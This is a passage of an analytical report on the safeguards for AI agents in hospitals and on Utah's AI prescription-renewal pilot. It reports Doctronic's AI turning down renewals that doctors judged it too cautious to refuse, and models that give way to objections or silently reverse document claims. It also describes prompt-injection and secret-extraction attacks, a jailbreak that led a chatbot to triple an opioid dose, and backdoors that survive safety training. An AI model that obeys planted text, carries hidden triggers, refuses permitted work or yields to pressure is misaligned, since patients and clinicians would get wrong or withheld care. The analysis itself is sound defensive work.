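Builders can reasonably reply to the case against general-purpose models that a system can be safer than its least reliable part. Hospitals rely on this when a second nurse checks a dose that the first has drawn up. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) bases a whole design on a comparison with fallible staff, which the ACM Queue article also makes. Staff decide whether to follow an order by who gave it, however it is worded, and they judge how far to trust each colleague. If software can make these judgements for a language model, the model's faults matter only when they get past all the safeguards.

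At the hallucination rates reported earlier, the example hospital's agent would give 5,900 wrong answers a year with GPT-6.2 Astra as its base and 400 with Gemini 4 Argon. A checker that catches 90% of errors would leave 590 with Astra and 40 with Argon. If a second checker catches 90% of the remaining errors, 59 and 4 would be left. On paper, then, two unremarkable checkers would bring the Argon agent under the hospital's limit of ten, while the Astra agent would need three.

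This assumes that each checker is as good at catching the errors the others missed as it is at catching errors in general. Suppose instead that a checker cannot see a share *s* of the model's errors at all, because it has the same blind spots, and catches a share *c* of the rest. Out of *E* errors, the number left is

*E* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)]

With *s* at 0.5 and *c* at 0.9, the checker stops only 45% of errors.

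| Base model | No checker | One checker, no shared blind spots | One checker, half shared | Two checkers, same half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 5,900 | 590 | 3,245 | 2,980 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 400 | 40 | 220 | 202 |

Adding more checkers of the same kind could never bring the totals below 2,950 and 200. Even a checker that caught every error it could detect would meet the limit only if it shared no more than 2.5% of Argon's blind spots. A check by the same model tends to repeat the original misses, as Shkolnikov points out, and models from different companies have learned from much of the same text. A drug database lookup fails for different reasons than a language model does, so it adds more protection than a check by a similar model.

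### Source and citation checks

Ordinary code can confirm that a cited guideline exists in the hospital's collection, that it is the current edition, and that a quoted sentence appears in it word for word. These checks catch invented references and quotations, but not citations of real sources that don't support the agent's claim.

Checking whether a passage supports a claim requires reading both, so a person or another model has to do it. A second model has an easier job because it only has to compare one claim with one passage, and it should catch many unsupported claims. But if the search returned the adult guideline for a child, or a forged guideline, the claim will match its source and pass. Instructions hidden in the passage can also affect the checker. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that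 a model used to screen for planted instructions is itself vulnerable to them.

Showing where a claim came from can help even when nothing checks the claim. In tests of Shkolnikov's design, the model attributed 92% of facts from less trusted sources to those sources, up from 0%. A pharmacist who sees that a dose came from a web page rather than the hospital's guideline has a reason to look it up.

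### Filters

A filter inspects a model's inputs or outputs. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid three secrets in a model's instructions. An automated attacker then tried to extract them, adapting its approach over up to 500 rounds. It broke all five individual defences that relied on a model's judgement, each within 300 rounds. The first to fail, at round 39, screened incoming messages with a list of suspicious patterns and a second model. A filter written in ordinary code, which blocked any reply containing text from the instructions, had no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

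That count of zero leaks is weak evidence, because the output filter blocked nearly the same thing that the test counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI testing, counted a leak when a secret or a run of words from the instructions appeared in the reply. A secret disclosed in altered form could therefore have passed the filter without being counted. Combining defences did help, however. With every defence except the output filter in place, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and those leaks were minor.

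The output filter worked because its builders knew exactly which text to look for. A hospital rarely knows in advance what a wrong answer will look like. It can use a filter that compares each dose with the maximum in a drug database, which would stop a tenfold overdose. But that filter would pass a dose that is safe for most adults and too high for a patient with failing kidneys. It would also pass a false statement that the patient has no allergies.

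Other filters estimate whether something is an attack, and they can be very effective without being certain. According to VentureBeat, professional attackers tested Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments, with ten attempts in each. They hijacked the model in 31.5% of attempts without Anthropic's safeguards and 0.5% with them, so the safeguards stopped about 98% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. In a coding environment, the safeguards stopped only about 70% of such attacks, reducing the success rate from 7.03% to 2.09%. A hospital can't assume that a safeguard will work as well in its setting as in a browser.

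The 0.5% figure applies to Anthropic's own browser products, and companies that use the model through the API don't get the safeguards built into those products. A hospital building its own agent on Opus 4.8 would therefore have started from 31.5%.

Tests on fixed collections of attacks can overstate how well filters work, as they can for models. Meta's filters cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that use tools. But Narisetty and colleagues cite an earlier study of twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. When attackers could adapt to the defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

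### Permission rules and fixed lists of actions

A permission rule applies when the model tries to act through other software. Ordinary code checks each proposed action against rules the builder wrote beforehand. If those rules allow the hospital's agent to read patient files but not to order drugs, the agent cannot place an order, even if a referral letter completely misleads the model into attempting one.

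Shkolnikov proves that a safeguard can prevent untrusted inputs from authorising an action. The safeguard gives every input a trust level based on the channel it arrives on. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, retrieved documents and web pages. Anything the model produces from several inputs takes the lowest of their levels, so combining a web page with a trusted guideline never makes the web page more trusted. An action goes ahead only if the inputs that control it meet a set threshold. Because there are only a few levels, Shkolnikov can prove the result by checking every combination.

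The proof assumes that the code is intact and the labels are right. If a doctor pastes a stranger's letter into a question, the letter could get the doctor's trust level. The proof also doesn't help much with tasks in which untrusted text has to lead to an action, such as adding an appointment from an email to a calendar. Some designs require the user to approve each such action, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

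Narisetty and colleagues, whose company makes similar security tools, tested an open-source security system called Progent on the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests it was weak, so the test doesn't show how well Progent would hold up against a skilled attacker. Progent also uses a language model to write and update its rules, and attackers could try to manipulate that model.

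The protection reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. A stricter design called CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less when used with a stronger model. Its developers reported that it completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack succeeded within the limits they had set for the attacker.

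The strictest rule is a short list of permitted actions. Nolla Health's acne service in Utah can choose from only eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The software may still pick the wrong one, but the likely result is redness or peeling. The harm can be no worse than what the most dangerous product on the list could do to the wrong patient.

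### Why the guarantee does not cover answers

Code can restrict the model's actions because the builder can list them in advance and state which are allowed. The hospital could restrict answers in the same way only if it had a list of every true and relevant statement about every patient and drug, and with such a list it would have little need for the model.

Shkolnikov proves the limit on the agent's actions but only measures how well its text resists planted instructions. With Gemma 4 26B, an open model, the design raised the share of attacks that failed to affect the text from 27% to 94%, and lowered the quality of ordinary answers by about 4%. When attackers adapted, the share was 87%. Shkolnikov calls the result of following a planted instruction "a quality failure, not an authority breach". Accepting the first to prevent the second is an excellent trade for an agent that sends payments,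 but for one that answers medicine questions, the quality failure may be a wrong dose shown to a nurse.

Narisetty and colleagues describe the same limit. Controls on actions do not stop a poisoned document from leading to a misleading summary, and CaMeL explicitly excludes such harms from its aims. Nor does the Progent test show that a hospital agent that only answers questions would be safe from them. In one set of office tasks, no attacks succeeded even without a defence, apparently because the model was reading and summarising and ignored instructions to do something else. But the attackers' goals were actions such as sending an email, so the test would have recorded a false summary as a failed attack.

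A hospital can guarantee some things about an agent's output by restricting what the agent may write. If the model only selects a passage from an approved guideline, and ordinary software displays it word for word, then every sentence on the screen is certain to come from the guideline. The passage may still be wrong for the patient, and models often choose a source even when none of the available ones is right. Displaying the passage's heading with it gives a nurse a chance to notice the mistake, for example when the dose for a child appears under "Adults".

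Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute have proposed a looser restriction. They would use language models only to transform supplied text, for instance by summarising or translating it, and not as a source of facts. For high-stakes work, this has the same advantages as retrieval.

Restricting the model to rewriting supplied text is harder to enforce than to adopt as a policy, because nothing inside the model stops it from drawing on its training. Models sometimes add unsupported claims even when given the right passage. The restriction also makes whoever supplies the text responsible for choosing the right one. This works well when a pharmacist selects a guideline page and asks for a plain-language version. If a search engine selects the page, retrieval errors return, as does the risk of planted instructions in the page. The proposal therefore suits discharge summaries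 and patient leaflets better than open questions, where much of the work is finding the right text.

### Doctronic and Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has tested how well permission rules work when an AI system acts rather than just answers questions. Since early 2026, residents have been able to renew prescriptions for $4 each through an AI system from Doctronic, a telehealth company. The trial runs under a programme that lets the state set aside laws temporarily. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the system confirms the patient's identity, looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about the patient's medical history. It then either renews the prescription or passes the patient to a doctor.

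The system can renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs. It can't issue new prescriptions or change a dose, and the list excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled drugs such as opioids. Before launch, Utah clinicians recommended removing several riskier drugs, and those drugs were taken off the list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

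In January 2026 Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI, tested Doctronic's public chatbot. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that Mindgard got it to repeat vaccine conspiracy theories, triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, said such systems were among the easiest things he had broken. Mindgard says it alerted Doctronic twice that month and that Doctronic closed the report both times.

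According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, replied that Mindgard had tested a different system from the one in Utah. In the Utah version, by his account, the drug comes from the patient's records, and other software checks the dose against clinical databases and rejects any drug not on the list. Pavelle said that someone might persuade the chatbot to say it would prescribe OxyContin, but that the chatbot cannot alter the code that makes the decision. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that the state's own review found hard stops against dispensing controlled drugs.

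If the code works as described, no conversation could get OxyContin from the Utah system, which is a good answer to the most alarming finding. Most of Mindgard's manipulations also affected only its own session, so other users would not have seen the false advice.

Mindgard's manipulation of Doctronic's chatbot could have effects outside the session only through the clinical note that the chatbot writes for a doctor. SC Media reports that Mindgard got an altered dose into such a note, which could then go to a clinician for approval. Pavelle told Axios that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide, and that Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled drugs whatever a note contains. Code therefore blocks this route for OxyContin. If a note gave the wrong dose of a permitted drug, a national service that allows new prescriptions would depend on the physician spotting the error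 in a routine-looking document from their own company.

Honest requests may be a bigger problem than deception. A renewal can follow every rule and still be wrong for the patient, for example because a recent blood test shows failing kidneys. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) quotes a warning from researchers in JAMA Internal Medicine: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The researchers found nothing in public documents to show that the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. The state says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but Nonalgorithmic points out that it includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that requires blood tests for safe use.

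The list has also needed correction, and the code enforces it exactly, including any mistakes by the people who wrote it. Four months into the pilot, Utah's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding questions about bleeding before any renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The state later dropped two drugs, according to HealthDay.

Early results come mostly from Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that, in the first five months, the company's doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. The more widely quoted figure is 97%, which is the share of renewals that at least one of two doctors approved. When the AI declined to renew, the doctors thought it too cautious 31% of the time.

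Between January and September, the system received 2,317 requests and completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic. In 13 cases, both reviewing doctors disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. If all 13 were among the completed renewals, the rate was above 2%. These disagreements don't show that patients were harmed, and the company reports no adverse events. But the rules in the code presumably allowed these 13 renewals, and only the doctors questioned them.

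In the summer, doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal. The plan was for them to check the first 250 requests in each group of drugs before the prescriptions went to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 after they had gone. The system would then work largely alone. Even if the doctors found no serious errors in 250 requests, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%. That is a loose standard for a blood thinner, though it might be acceptable for an acne cream.

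The pilot should be compared with how patients renew drugs now. The state's memorandum argues that a covering clinician often approves renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills from the dispensing record alone. Some patients also go without their medicine because renewing it is too much trouble. These are serious points in the pilot's favour, but the memorandum concedes that a pharmacist usually meets the patient in person, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

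### Human review

A reviewer can stop errors that no rule anticipates, but only with the right information. The Utah doctors judged whether each renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new diagnosis, the doctor didn't know about it. Human reviewers can therefore miss the same things as a model, even though people and models reason differently. A hospital can reduce this risk by giving its pharmacists the full patient record as well as the agent's summary.

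The only person checking a model's answer is often the person who asked the question. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* describes a randomised trial with nearly 1,300 members of the public. Each was given a medical scenario written by doctors and had to identify the likely condition and decide what to do, such as see a GP or go to hospital. Those who used a chatbot made no better decisions than those who used ordinary sources such as web searches. The chatbot users often didn't know what to tell the chatbot, and they struggled to separate good suggestions from bad ones in the same reply.

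The trial used models from 2024, including GPT-4o, and current models may be better at asking for missing details. It also tested laypeople with invented symptoms, so it provides little evidence about pharmacists. But the models had done well on standard medical tests without human users, so the problem lay in the conversations rather than in the models' medical knowledge. This is strong evidence against counting the user as a safeguard in a public medical service.

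Clinicians know more, but they can come to trust a system too much, a problem known as automation bias that worries the FDA. Better agents may make this worse. If the example hospital used Gemini 4 Argon and a checker that shared none of its blind spots, about 40 wrong answers a year would remain among as many as 90,000 correct ones. A pharmacist who reviewed 50 answers a day would see a wrong one about every 45 working days. After weeks of approving correct answers, the pharmacist would need unusual discipline to read the next one as carefully as the first.

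High agreement between reviewers and an AI system is therefore ambiguous. Doctors may approve 91% of renewals because the renewals are good, or partly because approving is easier. The Utah doctors did not approve everything, but they were Doctronic's employees, and the state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to review the results. A hospital could test its own reviewers by adding known errors to their queue, before anything reaches a patient, and counting how many they catch.

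Review also takes time. At two minutes an answer, checking 90,000 answers a year would take 3,000 hours, or about 58 hours a week. The hospital could send only the riskier answers to a pharmacist, such as those about blood thinners or children's doses, but wrong answers outside those groups would go unreviewed.

The more wrong answers reach the reviewers, the larger the share they must catch. If 40 reached them, they would have to catch 75% to meet the limit of ten. If 220 reached them because the checker shared half of Argon's blind spots, they would have to catch more than 95%. With Astra and the same checker, 3,245 would reach them, and they would have to catch about 99.7%.

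## The safety properties a base model would need

Checkers and reviewers have less to catch if the base model is better to begin with. Seven properties would help most against the weaknesses described so far, and a builder can supply some of them from outside the model:

| Property | What it means | Can something outside the model supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention at a set threshold | The model answers when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold the operator chooses, and otherwise declines | Mostly, with a separate filter |
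| Faithfulness to sources | The supplied documents support every claim the model attributes to them | Partly |
| Response to evidence alone | New evidence can change the answer, but insistence and rewording can't | Partly |
| No orders from data | Text in a document can inform the answer but can't change the task | For actions, but not for answers |
| Safety that survives fine-tuning | The model still passes every other test after the operator has trained it further | The operator can avoid the problem by not fine-tuning |
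| Fixed, documented versions | The operator knows which model is running, where it came from and when it will change | Only if the operator holds the weights, and then only in part |
| Detectable errors | A check that works differently from the model catches most of its wrong answers | The model and the check supply it together |

### Deriving a pass mark from the task

A benchmark score can't tell a hospital whether a model is good enough, because the answer depends on the job. For each kind of failure, the highest rate the hospital can accept is

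pass mark = failures allowed ÷ (occasions × share of failures that later checks miss)

The example hospital allows ten wrong answers a year from all causes. Suppose it allots six to questions the agent cannot answer correctly, two to correct answers the agent drops after a mistaken objection, and two to instructions planted in documents. As before, staff wrongly dispute 900 correct answers a year. Suppose also that 100 questions a year draw on a document with planted instructions.

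| Cause of failure | Occasions a year | Failures allowed | Pass mark with no later check | Pass mark if a later check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question the agent can't answer correctly | 10,000 | 6 | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| Mistaken objection | 900 | 2 | 0.22% | 2.2% |
| Planted text | 100 | 2 | 2% | 20% |

The most common situation has the strictest mark. The hospital can also loosen a mark by making the situation rarer. If it controlled its documents so that only ten questions a year involved planted text, the mark without a later check would rise from 2% to 20%. The figure for planted text in the last column is optimistic, because the text could mislead the checker too.

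### Abstention at a threshold the operator sets

The penalty formula given earlier also works in reverse, so an operator can derive the threshold from the cost of an error. If a wrong answer does *L* times as much harm as a right one does good, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives a threshold of

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

The article contrasts inventing a meaning for an acronym, which does little harm, with giving the wrong capacity limit for a lift. A hospital that thought a wrong dose did 99 times as much harm as a right dose did good would set the confidence threshold *t* at 0.99. A hospital with a fixed tolerance for wrong answers would still have to count the ones it releases.

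The hospital can test this property by putting the same questions to the model at several thresholds. Moon recommends reporting how often the model declines, whether its decisions follow the threshold, and which questions it answers. If the model declines a question at one threshold, it should also decline it at any stricter one, so the share of questions it answers should never rise as the threshold does. A model that declines everything would pass this test, so the hospital must also mark the answers.

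None of the models in the studies described earlier followed a stated threshold closely, and they didn't all err in the same direction. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, a 1% rise in Gemma 3 27B's confidence offset only about a 0.66% rise in the threshold, compared with about 1.49% for another model. A hospital therefore can't correct for the problem by making the same adjustment for every model.

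A filter outside the model can apply the hospital's threshold instead, provided the model produces a signal that is usually stronger for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibrating the filter may take little data. For one 7-billion-parameter model at a threshold of 0.75, Moon's filter scored worse than declining every question when calibrated on 100 marked questions, but better with 200, and only slightly better again with 2,540. At 0.9, even 2,540 questions weren't enough, and the example hospital needs a far stricter threshold.

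Terven and colleagues point to a related method, conformal abstention, which can keep the chance of releasing a wrong answer below a chosen limit. The limit applies to each question asked rather than each answer given, as does the hospital's stated tolerance. But the guarantee holds only while new questions come from the same mix as the calibration questions.

### Faithfulness to supplied sources

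A model that ignores the documents it is given can still answer correctly when they agree with its training, so a test of faithfulness needs documents that contradict its training. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, built such a test from 225 facts that had changed since the models were trained, including 62 from the FDA's records of drug labels. When the models were given identical search results, 1.0% of GPT-5.6 Luna's answers cited a page that contradicted them, compared with 9.4% for Qwen3-8B, the worst of the seven model configurations.

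Luna made no such errors on facts that had not changed, so its error rate in a hospital would depend on how often guidance changes. If 5% of the example hospital's questions concerned a recent change, an error rate of 1% on those questions would mean 50 contradicted citations a year, before any checks.

An agent's builder can prevent some failures. When Gemma-4-31B had to find the right page among search results, it endorsed an outdated claim about a sports player in 14 of 50 cases, and in all 14 it had not opened any pages. When Walters and colleagues put the same page into the prompt, the model never endorsed the claim. An agent like the one at Saint-Luc, which places whole documents in the prompt, avoids this failure.

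How close models come to perfect faithfulness depends heavily on the test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives hallucination rates of 1.8% to 5.4% for the 15 best models on a test of summarising news articles. On a harder test of answering from a supplied document, *The FACTS Leaderboard* reports scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than its predecessor, at 69.0%, although it was much better at recalling facts from memory. Newer models are now available, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a model that recalls more facts will also be more faithful to its sources.

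The measured rate of unsupported claims also depends on the grader. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) measured how often models added claims that their sources didn't contain. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5's answers was 0.25 when Haiku graded them itself and 0.56 when the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 did. Under Sonnet's grading, the results no longer distinguished Haiku from the model it was compared with. A standard automatic metric flagged all 20 responses in a hand-marked sample, including five that the author judged clean. By contrast, *Faithful by Design* (2026) found that another kind of automatic check missed unsupported claims in summaries of clinical trials.

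A grader that is wrong about even 1% of answers cannot confirm that a model fails on only one answer in 10,000. People have to settle the doubtful cases. Walters and colleagues had people do this, and let an automatic marker pass an answer but never fail one on a matter of judgement. The test should also run over several turns, because early mistakes carry forward. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) does this with 950 opening questions in four fields, including legal cases and medical guidelines. It requires a citation for each factual claim and fetches the full text of the source to check whether it supports the claim.

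### Answers that change with evidence but not with pressure or wording

The hospital could ask each test question in four versions: as written, reworded, followed by an objection that gives no reason, and followed by new evidence such as a blood test showing failing kidneys. Only the new evidence should change the answer.

Rewording a question can by itself greatly change a model's accuracy. Stanford HAI reports results from KaBLE, which tests whether models can distinguish what someone believes from what is true. On false beliefs, newer models averaged 95% accuracy when the belief was a third person's and 62.6% when it was the user's.

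The example hospital can accept an agent that gives way to 2.2% of mistaken objections if there is a later check. When a simulated patient argued for a close alternative, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 29.5% of conversations, more than 13 times the acceptable rate. Looking up a dose is easier because a guideline usually gives the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave in when patients asked for care that guidelines don't support. The hospital would have to measure how often the agent gives way in disputes about the hospital's own guidelines.

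Software can help by making the model look up evidence before it commits to an answer. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) tested an automatic rule of this kind on 64 cases in which a model needed evidence from a tool. The rule triggered 21 extra lookups, which corrected all ten wrong claims that the model had made without support and left unchanged 11 unsupported claims that happened to be right. The hospital could apply a similar rule whenever the agent is about to change an answer, but the model would still have to weigh the evidence properly against what the clinician says.

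### Refusing orders from data

The most direct test is to ask the model each question twice, once with planted text in the documents and once without, and count how many answers change. Most published tests count harmful actions instead, so they would miss a changed dose in an answer.

Whether current models pass depends on the attacker. Claude Opus 5 would meet the hospital's 2% mark against the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, but would fail even the looser 20% mark against the company's stronger automated attacker. Permission rules don't help an agent that only answers questions, so the hospital has to rely on the model and on controlling who can write to its sources.

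### Safety that survives fine-tuning, in a version that stays fixed

A hospital that fine-tunes its model needs to repeat all the other tests on the fine-tuned version, with the same pass marks. It should also repeat the fine-tuning from several random starting points, because the starting point alone can greatly change how often a model refuses harmful requests.

Some harmful behaviour survives safety training. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Anthropic in which backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off, persisted through all three main methods of safety training. It also cites an experiment in which medical misinformation made up 0.001% of a model's training text. The model became more likely to produce harmful medical text, but models trained on such data scored about as well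 on standard benchmarks as models trained without the misinformation.

Testing alone is therefore a poor way to detect tampering, so documentation is needed too. Goh and colleagues want suppliers to record where a model and its training data came from and any later changes. A hospital's security team would check this record and test for backdoors before the model is used with patients. If a model passes the early checks but fails a later one, they advise investigating rather than just rejecting it, because the failure may indicate a sophisticated attack.

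Stanford HAI reports that developers' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 in 2025, with training data among the weakest areas. The FDA's proposed master files would help only if developers chose to file them.

Keeping a version fixed is easier. A hospital that holds the weights can compute a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the original each time the model starts. A hospital that rents its model has to rely on the contract and its own regular tests.

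### Errors that independent checks can detect

A model with a low error rate can still be a bad base if nothing catches its errors. The hospital can measure how well its checker catches them by collecting wrong answers the agent has given and counting how many the checker stops. Invented errors are easier to produce but may also be easier to catch.

With Gemini 4 Argon as its base, the agent would take about three months to produce 100 wrong answers to test the checker on, and a more accurate agent would take longer.

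Software can check a model's answer more thoroughly when the answer is structured than when it is a paragraph of prose. If the model puts the drug, dose, unit and route in separate fields and quotes the guideline sentence it relied on, ordinary code can compare each field with a drug database and search the guideline for the sentence. Most current models can write in this format, but published studies rarely report how many of a model's errors a particular check would catch, so buyers have to measure this themselves.

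### What a clean test can prove

If a system fails at a true rate *p*, and trials are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing a rate below one in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. That is 110 days of questions at the example hospital, and 1,000 hours of a pharmacist's time at two minutes an answer. A single failure raises the number needed to about 47,000.

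To pass such a test reliably, a system has to be much safer than the tolerance requires. One that only just meets the tolerance will nearly always fail. Even a system with a true failure rate of one in 100,000, ten times better than required, has about a one in four chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials.

Testing each kind of failure separately takes far fewer trials. With a later check in place, the hospital's failure limit for questions the agent can't answer is 0.6%. Showing that the agent meets it would take 500 trials on such questions without a failure, and the limit for mistaken objections would take about 135. But this approach assumes that the hospital knows how often each situation arises and that the checker catches 90% of the agent's errors.

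Trials also have to be independent for such a bound to hold, and many aren't. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, a Gemma 4 model made no unsupported claims in 512 responses, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the rate of such claims. But the prompts came from 256 templates, with two responses for each. If both responses to a template always succeed or fail together, there are only 256 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1.2%.

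### The assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts

A public challenge in 2026 shows that a clean record can prove little about an agent's resistance to attackers. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI agent an email address and a secret file, and invited readers of the technology forum Hacker News to make it reveal the file's contents. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with about 15 lines of security instructions. According to Irarrázaval's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (2026), it received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders in three days. Some senders posed as administrators, auditors or the agent's future self. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, reported that by June there had been 6,000 attempts and nobody had extracted the secret.

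If the attempts were independent, the bound would be 3/6,000, or one success in 2,000. That is an impressive result for 15 lines of instructions, but it is still five times the example hospital's tolerance. The attempts weren't independent, though, since one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each of the roughly 2,000 participants counts as one trial, the bound rises to one in 670.

The agent's behaviour also changed during the challenge. After a few hundred attacks it began skipping emails that looked like earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. At around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the number of emails suggested a security exercise. A hospital's agent that received a single altered referral letter would have no such warning.

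The 3/*n* bound applies only to people and emails like those in the sample. It doesn't cover a skilled attacker with a new method, however large *n* is. Irarrázaval notes that most attempts were one-off messages, and considers someone patient enough to exchange 20 emails with the agent more dangerous. In the computer-use tests described earlier, attackers who could try up to 200 times succeeded against the same model in most cases.

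The labs' training seems to have made these attacks much harder, but Willison sensibly still advises against running a system in which a successful one could do irreversible damage. A test by attackers who can adapt is most useful to the hospital when they succeed, because that proves a weakness exists, whereas failure shows only that those attackers couldn't find one with the time and methods they had.

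### Closing the hospital's gap

The best case so far combines Argon with a checker that catches 90% of errors and shares none of the model's blind spots. It releases 40 wrong answers in 100,000 questions, four times the tolerance. The following changes would each bring the number down to the limit:

| Change | What it would take | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| More abstention | Cut the hallucination rate from 4% to 1% | Fewer correct answers |
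| A better checker | Catch 97.5% of errors instead of 90% | Needs almost complete independence from the model |
| Narrower scope | Exclude the fifth of questions that cause four-fifths of the errors | Pharmacists answer 20,000 more questions a year |
| Some of each | Cut the hallucination rate to 2% and catch 95% of errors | A smaller amount of the first two costs |

Moon's results give an idea of how many correct answers are lost when models abstain. Across 12 small open models, a calibrated filter with a threshold of 0.5 let through answers to 46% of questions, and 29% of those answers were wrong. At 0.9, only 11% were wrong, but the filter let through answers to just 4% of questions. Without abstaining, these models would have been right on only 35% to 61% of the questions, so stronger models should lose fewer correct answers, though probably still a lot.

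A checker's independence matters more than its diligence. Two checkers that each catch 90% of the errors they can detect would together stop 99% of those errors, but the system would still miss the target if more than about 1.5% of Argon's errors were undetectable to both. A drug database or a pharmacist with the full patient record is more likely to be independent enough than a second language model.

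Because the tolerance is a rate, narrowing the scope helps only if the agent is worse at the excluded questions than at the rest. If the hospital dropped three-quarters of its questions at random, the agent would release ten wrong answers instead of 40, but the tolerance for the remaining 25,000 questions would be 2.5, so it would still be four times over. If the hospital instead excluded the questions in the table about children's doses, failing kidneys and rare interactions, eight wrong answers would remain among 80,000 questions, which is exactly the permitted rate.

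This is also the easiest change to try. Goh and colleagues recommend starting with a clearly bounded function and testing the model on local cases. The hospital can then add each new group of questions once it has evidence for that group. It could use its own records to identify which questions to exclude.

The changes in the table use up all ten permitted errors. If other failures, such as giving in to objections, account for four of those errors, the hospital needs almost a sevenfold reduction instead of a fourfold one.

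### Where the properties conflict

The agent becomes less useful as it declines more questions, so the hospital needs a second pass mark to stop it from meeting the safety mark by declining too many. The hospital might require the agent to answer at least 80% of the questions it can answer correctly, or 72,000 a year. If no setting of the filter meets both marks, the model is unsuitable for that range of questions.

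Firmness and openness to correction seem to conflict in a similar way, but an agent does better to hold firm when an objection comes without reasons. Suppose staff dispute half of the 40 wrong answers that the agent releases each year, and only 1% of the 90,000 correct ones. They are then 50 times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a correct one, yet an agent that always gave way would fix 20 answers a year and spoil 900. As the agent releases fewer wrong answers, a larger share of the objections will be mistaken.

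The same reasoning doesn't justify ignoring evidence, which Claude Opus 5 often did even when a suggestion came from a trustworthy source. A hospital therefore has to set separate pass marks for handling objections with and without evidence, and reject a model that meets one by failing the other.

Less obviously, faithfulness conflicts with the training that teaches models not to spread falsehoods. For *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents that differed only in whether the central claim agreed with what models believe, and asked models to summarise them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the claim faithfully for about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it didn't.

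When a model doesn't faithfully report what a document claims, it matters to a hospital what the model does instead. A pharmacist can see a refusal and open the document, but a silent reversal would give the pharmacist the opposite of what the document says. On safety-related documents, Claude mostly refused when it wasn't faithful, and it silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. The open model Tulu-3 70B did so 46.9% of the time after training that taught it to favour preferred replies over rejected ones, up from 6.2% before.

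Perfect faithfulness isn't ideal either, because a model that repeated a forged dose without comment would do what the attacker wanted. The test's false documents read like reports of large institutional studies, much as a forged guideline would. The best response is to report the document's claim and add, separately, that it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Zahraei and colleagues count that as faithful, but few models did it often. Gemma-3 27B did so in 24.4% of cases.

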